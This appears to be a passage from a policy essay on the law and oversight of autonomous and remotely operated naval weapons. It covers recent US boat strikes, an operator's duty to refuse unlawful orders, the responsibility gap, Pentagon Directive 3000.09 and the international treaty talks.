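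President Trump says that the United States is in an "armed conflict" with Latin American cartels, and his administration defends the strikes as self-defence. *US military says it killed 11 people in strikes* (Bertrand, 2026) reports that a classified legal opinion treats members of at least two dozen listed groups as enemy combatants. Critics in Congress and some legal experts reply that Congress has not authorised such a war and that the dead were civilians. Before September 2025, the Coast Guard stopped drug boats and the courts tried their crews. The Coast Guard still seizes drugs in the eastern Pacific without lethal force.

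If no armed conflict exists, the law of naval warfare does not apply, and the crews are criminal suspects whom the authorities should normally arrest. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026) reports that the UN special rapporteur Ben Saul found the attacks unlawful and said they plausibly amounted to crimes against humanity. If an armed conflict does exist, the administration still has to show that each boat was a military objective. The military has published little evidence that the boats carried drugs, and carrying drugs is not on the San Remo Manual's list of conduct that exposes a merchant ship to attack.

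The strongest criticism concerns the first day. The initial blast killed nine of the 11 people aboard and left two men on the severed bow, shirtless and without weapons or radios. TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed* cites two people familiar with a classified video. One said it shows the men trying for about an hour to turn the wreck over. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded the operation, judged that cocaine was keeping the wreck afloat and that someone might recover it. He ordered further strikes, which killed both men.

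The White House said the follow-up strike was "in self-defense", to make sure the boat was destroyed, and that it complied with the law of armed conflict. Senator Tom Cotton, who saw the video, said the men were trying to right a boat loaded with drugs "so they could stay in the fight". Some legal scholars told the Associated Press that killing survivors would be illegal whether or not there was an armed conflict (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors*, 2026). The Pentagon's manual calls attacks on shipwrecked people "clearly illegal".

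Reports also describe a dispute over whether the men were waving to surrender, but the law protects shipwrecked people who refrain from hostile acts, whether or not they surrender. The administration's case therefore holds only if righting a wrecked boat counts as a hostile act, which is hard to accept when the men had no weapons and no means of calling for help.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth attributed the second strike to the "fog of war" and said he had seen no survivors himself. But unnamed sources cited in Castanet's *Pentagon knew boat attack left survivors but still launched a follow-on strike* said the Pentagon knew there were survivors. *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025) reports that Bradley asked his command's senior lawyer for advice before ordering the strike. According to an unnamed lawmaker's account of Bradley's classified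 testimony, the lawyer considered the strike lawful and nobody in the room objected (NextShark, *Military lawyer's role in Caribbean strike comes under scrutiny*).

If these accounts are right, the people in charge had a clear picture, most of an hour to decide and access to a lawyer. The crew of the Vincennes had none of these. Better sensors or a longer veto window would therefore have made no difference. The Pentagon's inspector general is reviewing whether the campaign followed the military's six-phase targeting process, but not whether the strikes were legal, and an attack can pass through all six phases and still be unlawful.

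### Ukrainian attacks on tankers

In late November 2025 Ukrainian sea drones hit two tankers, the Kairos and the Virat, in the Black Sea off Turkey. Ukraine regards such ships as part of a "shadow fleet" that carries Russian oil despite sanctions, and argues that the oil pays for Russia's war. Russia called the attacks piracy, and Turkey complained that they endangered shipping in its economic zone.

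Ukraine's case is easier to make under the Newport Manual's view of war-sustaining activity than under a reading that requires a direct link to the fighting. The ships were also reportedly sailing under the flag of Gambia, a neutral state, which would give them more protection. Ukraine could argue that the flag was false or that the ships were in Russia's service.

A sea drone's operator cannot settle these legal questions. The Leipzig test would not require them to refuse the order, because careful lawyers disagree about whether such an attack is lawful. The duty to refuse therefore applies much more clearly to orders to shoot at people in lifeboats than to orders to attack particular merchant ships, and most of the difficult decisions at sea concern which merchant ships to attack.

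### Can an operator refuse in practice?

An operator who refuses an order as unlawful has to tell a superior, usually in the middle of an operation, that the order is a crime. The operator may be punished for disobedience if they are wrong, and even if they are right, they may be replaced by a colleague who will carry out the attack. A navy could make refusal more effective by having the console suspend the attack until someone outside that chain of command has reviewed it.

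Distance makes refusal easier in some ways. Eck's crew feared that aircraft would find them, whereas an operator ashore is safe and can telephone a lawyer. Distance doesn't always hide the victims. One person who described the September video said, "You could see their faces". But Dithmar and Boldt learned the facts by talking to people in the boats, which an operator watching a silent video from another continent can't do.

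An operator may not know important facts about a target. In a lawsuit, Ecuadorian fishermen allege that two armed drones from an American vessel hit their boat in March 2026 and severely burned two of the 17 crew. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours earlier and found no contraband. If the claim is true, the inspection result was in the Ecuadorian navy's records, and an operator could not have learned it from a camera.

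The operator may also not know how the target was chosen. US Southern Command has justified strikes by citing "confirmed intelligence" without publishing it. Software for an armed USV might combine a boat's route, owner and radio traffic into a single label, "hostile", and send the operator only that label. An operator who asks why the boat was labelled hostile may not get an answer in time.

This gives navies a perverse incentive to tell their operators less, because a subordinate's legal duty to refuse an order depends on what he or she knew or should have known. Devitt similarly argues that a commander who receives partial information chosen to serve somebody's agenda is not acting freely enough to be morally responsible. A console could instead show the operator the legal ground for each attack and the source and age of the evidence. The regulations should also state plainly that the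 operator may refuse, since the doctor on U-852 did not know whether he could.

### Removing the people who might refuse

Suppose that carrying out an unlawful order takes ten people, each of whom would refuse with probability 5%, and that any one refusal stops the attack (all invented figures). If they decide independently, the chance that someone stops it is

1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

With a single operator, the chance falls to 5%. With no human in the loop, nobody can refuse the individual attack, although those who program, arm and launch the boat could still refuse to take part if they knew what it was for.

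The 40% figure is almost certainly too optimistic. Lenz's objection did not lead the others on U-852 to refuse, and people in groups tend to conform. If nobody in the room objected in September 2025, adding five more people with the same training and legal advice might have changed nothing. Refusals are most likely to help when the people involved report to different superiors and have seen the evidence for themselves.

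Supporters of autonomy can answer that software could also block unlawful orders. An "ethical governor" of the kind Ronald Arkin proposed could prevent attacks on any ship on the list of notified hospital ships, whoever gave the order, without the career risk a human operator would face for refusing. It would also stop an operator who wanted to commit murder without orders. But a commander who can edit the list can remove the block, so the governor is a useful check on unlawful orders only if changing it requires the agreement of someone the commander does not control.

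Giving one operator many boats has a similar effect to removing operators. If one operator supervises 12 boats, their refusal can stop 12 unlawful attacks, but a commander who wants those attacks to go ahead needs only one willing operator.

### Who may have to answer

Several people and the state may all be responsible for the same wrongful attack. The table lists the usual grounds for responsibility and the main difficulty with each.

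| Who | Why they might be responsible | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Approved an attack, or let it go ahead, when they knew or should have known that it was unlawful | May have seen only what the software displayed |
| Commander | Ordered the attack, launched a craft unfit for those waters, or failed to stop subordinates' crimes | May not have foreseen this particular attack |
| Remote captain | The state put them in charge of the vessel | May have had little real control |
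| Developer | Hid a known fault or misreported test results | Worked years earlier and did not choose where to use the craft |
| State | Answers for what its armed forces do and owes compensation for breaches | May deny the breach, and no individual is punished |

Remote captains are new to this law. *The Warship's Remote Operator* (Cheema and Sarandinaki, 2024), by two US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, argues that the master of a fully autonomous vessel is whoever the state appoints, and that the most important point in international law is that someone can be held responsible. In 2023, a working group at the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, took a similar approach to commercial ships. It proposed that a human should always be responsible and able to intervene, but need not be aboard and may be in charge of several ships.

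The US Navy's test vessels Ranger and Mariner show how control can be divided. They crossed the Pacific in 2023 with civilian crews ordered to watch and to interfere only if absolutely necessary. News reports described a large red button that would stop the ship and return manual control to the captain on board within seconds. Cheema and Sarandinaki point out that this button makes it harder to argue that a remote naval officer has full control. Having a civilian captain may also make the vessel a naval auxiliary instead of a warship. If so, a commissioned officer would have to take over before the vessel could lawfully attack.

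Cheema and Sarandinaki nevertheless conclude that the remote operator is responsible for any violation, however weak her control. This ensures that an investigator can always identify someone responsible, but it is unfair to the operator if the link failed or the vessel attacked before she could see the target. A better answer follows from their own list of the decisions people make before an attack: to build the vessel, give it a purpose, set its limits and launch it. Whoever made each decision should answer for it.

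### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow doubts that these decisions are enough. In *Killer Robots* (2007), written before his work with Lucas on armed craft at sea, he argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considers three candidates for a killing by a truly autonomous weapon:

- The programmer may have warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, and cannot predict what it will choose once it acts on its own.
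- The commander gave the order to deploy, but that order did not determine which target the weapon chose.
- The machine made the choice, but punishing it makes no sense because it cannot suffer.

Sparrow concludes that nobody can fairly take the blame, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong. Later writers call this the responsibility gap.

The usual reply is that commanders are responsible for the risks they take. A commander who sends a USV into a crowded strait, knowing that half the targets it nominates there are wrong, is still to blame for an attack on a fishing boat, even without knowing which boat it would hit. Devitt adds that people routinely feel responsible for the delayed results of their actions, as a gardener does for a harvest six months after planting. Legal scholars she cites argue that a distant craft can still be under command if an identifiable person directs its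 activities and answers for its behaviour.

This reply works well for reckless launches, but less well if the commander tested the craft properly, chose a quiet area and set sensible limits, and the software still sank a ferry. That commander may have committed no crime. A careful human gunner who made an honest mistake wouldn't have committed one either, so the law already allows for some wrongful deaths without a guilty individual. Command responsibility is also hard to apply, because it makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes they should have prevented, and a boat can't commit a crime.

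State responsibility fills part of this gap. The families of the ferry's passengers would have to prove only that the state's forces carried out an unlawful attack, not which officer or engineer made the mistake. The United States compensated the families of those who died on Flight 655 without admitting legal liability. Large enough payments give a state a reason to buy safer weapons, though they don't satisfy Sparrow's demand for someone to blame.

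### Blaming the operator

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, warns in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that human operators may take the blame for failures they could not control. This could happen to an operator in or on the loop, whose presence seems to close the gap in responsibility because they could have stopped the attack. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of her cases, a light in the control room misled operators about a valve, and much of the blame fell on them.

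The earlier example of 12 nominations in 60 seconds illustrates the risk, because nine attacks went ahead without review. An inquiry could truthfully say that the operator had a veto and did not use it, even though the people who chose the number of boats and the length of the veto window had made it impossible to review those nine attacks. The Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand for not aborting a missile was in a similar position, if Hawley is right that the crew could not have known what they had fired at.

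Devitt uses the term "cooked apple" for a sane, well-meaning soldier whose reduced role in a complex system has left them without the freedom, knowledge or ability to act well. She argues that such people are not responsible for their decisions. That seems right, but it must not excuse operators who could have acted and chose not to. The conditions for a working safeguard are a fair test of responsibility. An operator who had the time, evidence, authority and communications link to stop an unlawful attack, and still let it proceed, should be held responsible. If any of these was missing, investigators should turn to whoever designed, bought or commanded the system that way.

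Unfair blame can also make another wrongful attack more likely. Devitt warns that people who feel powerless over a fast system may avoid intervening, even when things are going badly, to escape blame for the result. For the same reason, an operator might keep quiet about a mistaken target nomination that they nearly approved, and the navy would lose its best chance to correct the software.

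## What national policy and the treaty talks require

To stop a wrongful attack, an operator needs time, evidence, authority and a working communications link, and depends on other people to provide them. Governments could require their navies to provide these things, or could forbid any attack that a person has not approved. The main American policy sets requirements for training, displays and testing but does not require a person to approve each attack.

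### Human judgment in the American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when a weapon uses force. American officials deliberately left "appropriate" vague. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 government paper that calls it a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

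According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment in this sense means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not control of the weapon itself. A commander who sets a USV's area, hours and permitted targets before launch could therefore satisfy the rule without approving any individual attack.

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself. This category includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can stop, so it covers weapons with a human on the loop as well as those with a human out of the loop.

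Semi-autonomous weapons come closest to having a human in the loop, but a human does not always choose the specific target. A homing missile that selects its ship after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures maximize the likelihood that the seeker will find only the intended targets. By that standard, the Harpoon that hit the Indian freighter Jagvivek in 1988 was probably semi-autonomous, although the pilot who fired it had not selected the freighter.

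An operator may also select a group, such as "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels", and leave the software to choose among its members, but a general type of target does not qualify as a group. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that the Pentagon has not made clear how tightly bounded a group must be, and gives the example of a tank formation that scatters in the 20 minutes before a drone swarm arrives. Missile boats could scatter much farther. At 30 knots, each could be anywhere within 10 nautical miles of its starting point after 20 minutes, an area of about 314 square nautical miles that may also contain fishing boats. A USV searching all of it for members of the flotilla does much the same job as a USV searching for a type of boat, and the directive would class the latter USV as autonomous.

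### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the armed forces put it into service. These officials have to verify, among other things, that:

- the weapon allows appropriate human judgment
- it completes attacks within the time and area its commander intends, and otherwise breaks off or asks an operator
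- its way of selecting targets takes account of the risk to "non-targets"
- lawyers have reviewed it, and testers have tried it, or plan to, under realistic conditions that include enemy interference

If the software, mission, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially, the weapon needs new approval. A navy that tested a USV in an empty bay would therefore probably need new approval to send it into a crowded strait. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for "urgent military need", but the Pentagon must now notify Congress of any waiver.

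Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, though the rules on judgment, testing and legal review still apply to them. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons that are not intended to work autonomously in any mode. Another covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against attacks that are urgent or large enough to overwhelm its defences, provided the weapons target equipment, such as incoming missiles. The second exemption fits Phalanx and Aegis in their automatic modes, where the case for speed is strongest.

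A separate exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels, and it does not mention urgent or overwhelming attacks. Read literally, it would let the Navy skip the senior review for a gun on a USV that fires by itself at approaching boats, with an operator able to stop it, even if the boats approached slowly. The condition is looser for uncrewed vessels than for crewed ones, although a crewed ship has far more reason to fire early.

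Two limits narrow the exemption. The targets must be "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people, but a fast boat is equipment that usually has people in it, and the directive leaves the definition of the word to another document. The operator must also be able to stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A half-second veto window would hardly meet that condition, but nobody has set a minimum time, so the reviewers or the Navy would have to decide how long is enough.

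The directive does not cover mines. If the Navy classed a UUV that waits on the seabed as a mine, only the law on mines, other Pentagon rules and the commander's orders would limit it. Classing it as an autonomous weapon would instead require three senior officials to approve it twice.

The directive has no separate rule for a lost communications link. Its definitions partly cover the case, because a semi-autonomous boat that started choosing new targets whenever an enemy jammed it would be an autonomous weapon and would need the senior review. The directive's safety guidelines aim to reduce "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. They do not address deliberate crimes, such as a commander ordering an attack on a hospital ship. Another paragraph requires everyone who uses these weapons to follow the law of war.

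### How strict the review is in practice

Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the senior review is. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through it. Congress should know more, because the law requires that its defence committees receive an annual report, until the end of 2029, on the autonomous weapons the Pentagon has approved and deployed.

Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, and it found no reports to the contrary. But the Pentagon has not confirmed this, and some projects may later produce such weapons. One of them, Project Whiplash, aims to build autonomous armed jet skis.

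Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind the aircraft-identification experiments, led the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Both descriptions seem fair, since a strict review could keep a dangerous boat out of service, but the officials who conduct it work for the same department that is trying to acquire the boat.

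### The 2026 order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. Searches up to early December found no updated version. The Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, in which case it has to notify the defence committees within 30 days.

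The memorandum could be used to argue for either a looser or a stricter text. It directs officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and some senators fear that the senior review will count as one. It also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to take corrective action. A submerged UUV out of contact would not meet that definition if the Pentagon applied it to each attack, but almost any weapon would if correcting the software between patrols was enough.

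Suppliers are unlikely to impose stricter limits. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy in January requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. When the AI company Anthropic refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against it.

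The Pentagon is building a new command to field uncrewed weapons faster and plans for it to start work by October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The milestones she lists concern the command's commander, careers in robotics and powers to buy equipment, but none concerns who approves an attack.

### Is a human always in the loop?

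The Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not release it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. A chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying on AI output without human oversight and makes commanders responsible for following the law of war.

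When asked about this, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This reply is consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing present practice and the doctrine a possible future. Its meaning also depends on what counts as a critical decision. If switching Phalanx to automatic mode counts, a human makes the critical decision even though nobody approves the shots that follow.

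Another official went further, telling NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's text does not support this, since it defines weapons that attack without further human input and sets out how officials may approve them. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision that "human in the loop" had never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the revised directive does not use the phrase either. A senator who wanted a guarantee that people approve every attack would need legislation.

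More automation could also prevent some mistakes. Early in the war with Iran, the US struck an Iranian girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automatic check against public maps might flag such errors for human review. A naval version would check each proposed target against the list of notified hospital ships and against ferry timetables.

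The Navy plans to add its own rules through Admiral Caudle's Delegated Autonomy Levels. The criteria he has described mostly test military ability, and a boat could meet them while still mistaking trawlers for missile boats. The levels should not let a commander bypass the senior review, because the directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval. Without that approval, a commander could not move a boat bought as semi-autonomous up a level during a battle and let it choose its own targets.

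### Congress and the auditors

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing much of the directive into law. According to Liang, its draft of the annual defence bill would keep the phrase about appropriate human judgment and add more specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, receive adequate data from it, and intervene or end an attack. The weapon would need a fail-safe way to return to manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

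Prevented attacks are missing from the public record. The register could fill that gap if crews report a near miss whenever an operator refuses a mistaken nomination. The demand for intervention is harder to interpret. If it applied at every moment, it would rule out autonomous attacks by submerged UUVs, but Liang writes that the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The drafters may therefore mean a form of intervention that works only when there is a link.

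The House committee's version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. In October, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described another Senate-only section of the same bill as still awaiting a decision on the final text. The testing rules would also depend on funding for the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon asked Congress to cut by two thirds.

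The people who build the Pentagon's AI systems have not always followed its guidelines for responsible AI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published its report on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* says that six officials had identified risks in using their projects in operations, four said their requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its 10 posts.

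Ten projects are too few to represent the other 290, and some of the ten were not weapons. The principles also come from a non-binding memo. Directive 3000.09, by contrast, requires a monitoring plan before a weapon that needs senior review enters service. The survey is still a reason to ask who collects the data on each armed boat's mistakes and who reads it.

### Other countries' policies

Britain's wording sounds stronger than America's but could allow much the same practices. The Cove, an Australian Army website, cites a 2024 British policy that requires "appropriate human oversight" and a wider framework in which Britain promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Control is more than judgment, the American term, but if involvement only has to suit the context, a British officer could also justify a human on the loop, or perhaps careful limits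 before launch. NATO's principles require "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

China proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper for the international talks. It described such weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to fall under the ban, an off switch would exempt it. The ban would then allow a Chinese USV with a human on the loop, along with most weapons that any navy is likely to build. The paper was a treaty proposal and put no duty on China's own fleet.

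France takes a position between these, rejecting fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepting weapons with some autonomous functions that stay under human command. The effect of this policy, like that of the British wording, depends largely on whether a commander who sets the limits of a three-day patrol still counts as commanding an attack on the third day. None of these policies clearly requires a person to approve each attack on a ship.

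### Whether the law already requires a human decision

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013) that the law of war does not require a human decision for every attack. If they are right, vague national policies matter more. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions and weigh civilian harm, but no treaty requires a person to approve each shot. In their view, a human still decides by choosing to launch a particular weapon in particular circumstances, and the attack is unlawful if the weapon cannot meet the law's requirements in those circumstances.

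State practice supports them. Navies have long used mines and automatic ship defences, and the 1907 convention restricted mines without requiring anyone to approve each explosion.

Their argument still leaves limits on when commanders can let a USV attack without human approval. If half the targets a USV nominates in a strait are wrong, sending it there to attack without approval would be very hard to reconcile with the duty to distinguish. The duty to take feasible precautions may also require human approval for a particular attack, even though no general rule does. If a USV needs half an hour to reach a freighter, asking an operator places almost no burden on the navy, which would struggle to explain why that precaution was not feasible.

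The ICRC starts from the fact that these duties belong to people. Someone who launches a weapon without knowing what it will attack, or when, may be unable to make the judgments the law requires. In a 2021 position, the ICRC called for new binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons with unpredictable effects, ban those that target people, and limit the rest. The limits would cover the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and people would have to be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time. One suggested limit would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature.

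This last limit would matter a lot at sea because it would exclude merchant ships, whose status is hardest for sensors to judge. An autonomous USV could attack a frigate, but a human would have to decide whether to attack a freighter.

Schmitt and Thurnher interpret current law more accurately than the ICRC, which partly concedes the point by calling for new rules. But the ICRC better explains the problem with making lawfulness depend on a commander's foresight. After an attack, a court would have to reconstruct what the commander knew about the traffic and the software days earlier, whereas anyone with the boat's records could check whether it stayed inside a fixed area or attacked a merchant ship.

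### The treaty talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2017. A draft it was discussing in 2025 called for human judgment and control suited to the context. This wording combined two ideas that divide the participants, the judgment promised in American policy and the meaningful control that many campaigners want.

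A five-day conference in Geneva in November 2026 gave the experts two more years. According to Anews, they are to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should bind states. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered negotiations on such a treaty straight away. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

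Support for negotiating is much wider than support for a ban. The ICRC noted that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument the previous month, in a UN General Assembly committee. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries that want to ban these weapons in advance. Supporters of a treaty argue that machines should not decide who dies, that there may be no one accountable for the deaths, and that national policies can change without notice.

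The United States does not support a ban on autonomous weapons. It argued in 2018 that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less danger to civilians, and its officials say the country may have to develop such weapons if competitors do. Russia has long maintained that existing law is enough. A navy can also object that a country that keeps a treaty could lose ships to one that breaks it.

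The talks work by consensus, so a few naval powers can weaken or block a text that most states want. Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did to ban anti-personnel landmines in 1997, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. If the countries with armed USVs stayed out, the treaty would protect merchant crews mainly through political pressure.

### Three systems under five rules

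The table applies the main proposals to a USV hunting enemy ships, a UUV out of contact and a crewed ship's automatic defences. For comparison, the last row shows a simple rule that a person must approve every attack.

| Rule | USV hunting ships | UUV out of contact | Ship's automatic defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review, unless an operator selects each target or a particular group | The same, unless the Navy classes it as a mine | No senior review if an operator supervises and the attack is urgent or overwhelming |
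| Senate committee's draft | A way to intervene, and records of each target selection | Probably no autonomous attacks, if intervention must always be possible | An override, and records |
| China's 2022 proposal | Permitted if someone can stop it | Banned only if it also has the other listed features | Permitted |
| ICRC's limits | Warships only, in a limited area and time, under supervision | Very little use without a link | Permitted against missiles, with supervision |
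| Approval of every attack | An operator approves each target | Hold fire until it can ask | No automatic mode |

The simple rule would protect freighters from USVs better than any of the others, but it would also ban the automatic mode that a crew needs against a missile ten seconds away. A treaty could avoid this by requiring approval for every attack except the urgent defence of a crewed ship. The directive already makes nearly the same distinction, but only to decide which weapons need a senior review. Under such a treaty, the USV could still hunt warships if an operator approved each attack. The UUV would lose the most, because it would have to surface or send a message before attacking. Navies that rely on submarines and mines would resist that.

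Other states would also find it hard to check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot tell from a boat's hull whether its software waits for human approval, and its owner could change that setting in minutes. The target-selection records in the Senate committee's draft would be better evidence if they survived the explosion and the navy agreed to release them.
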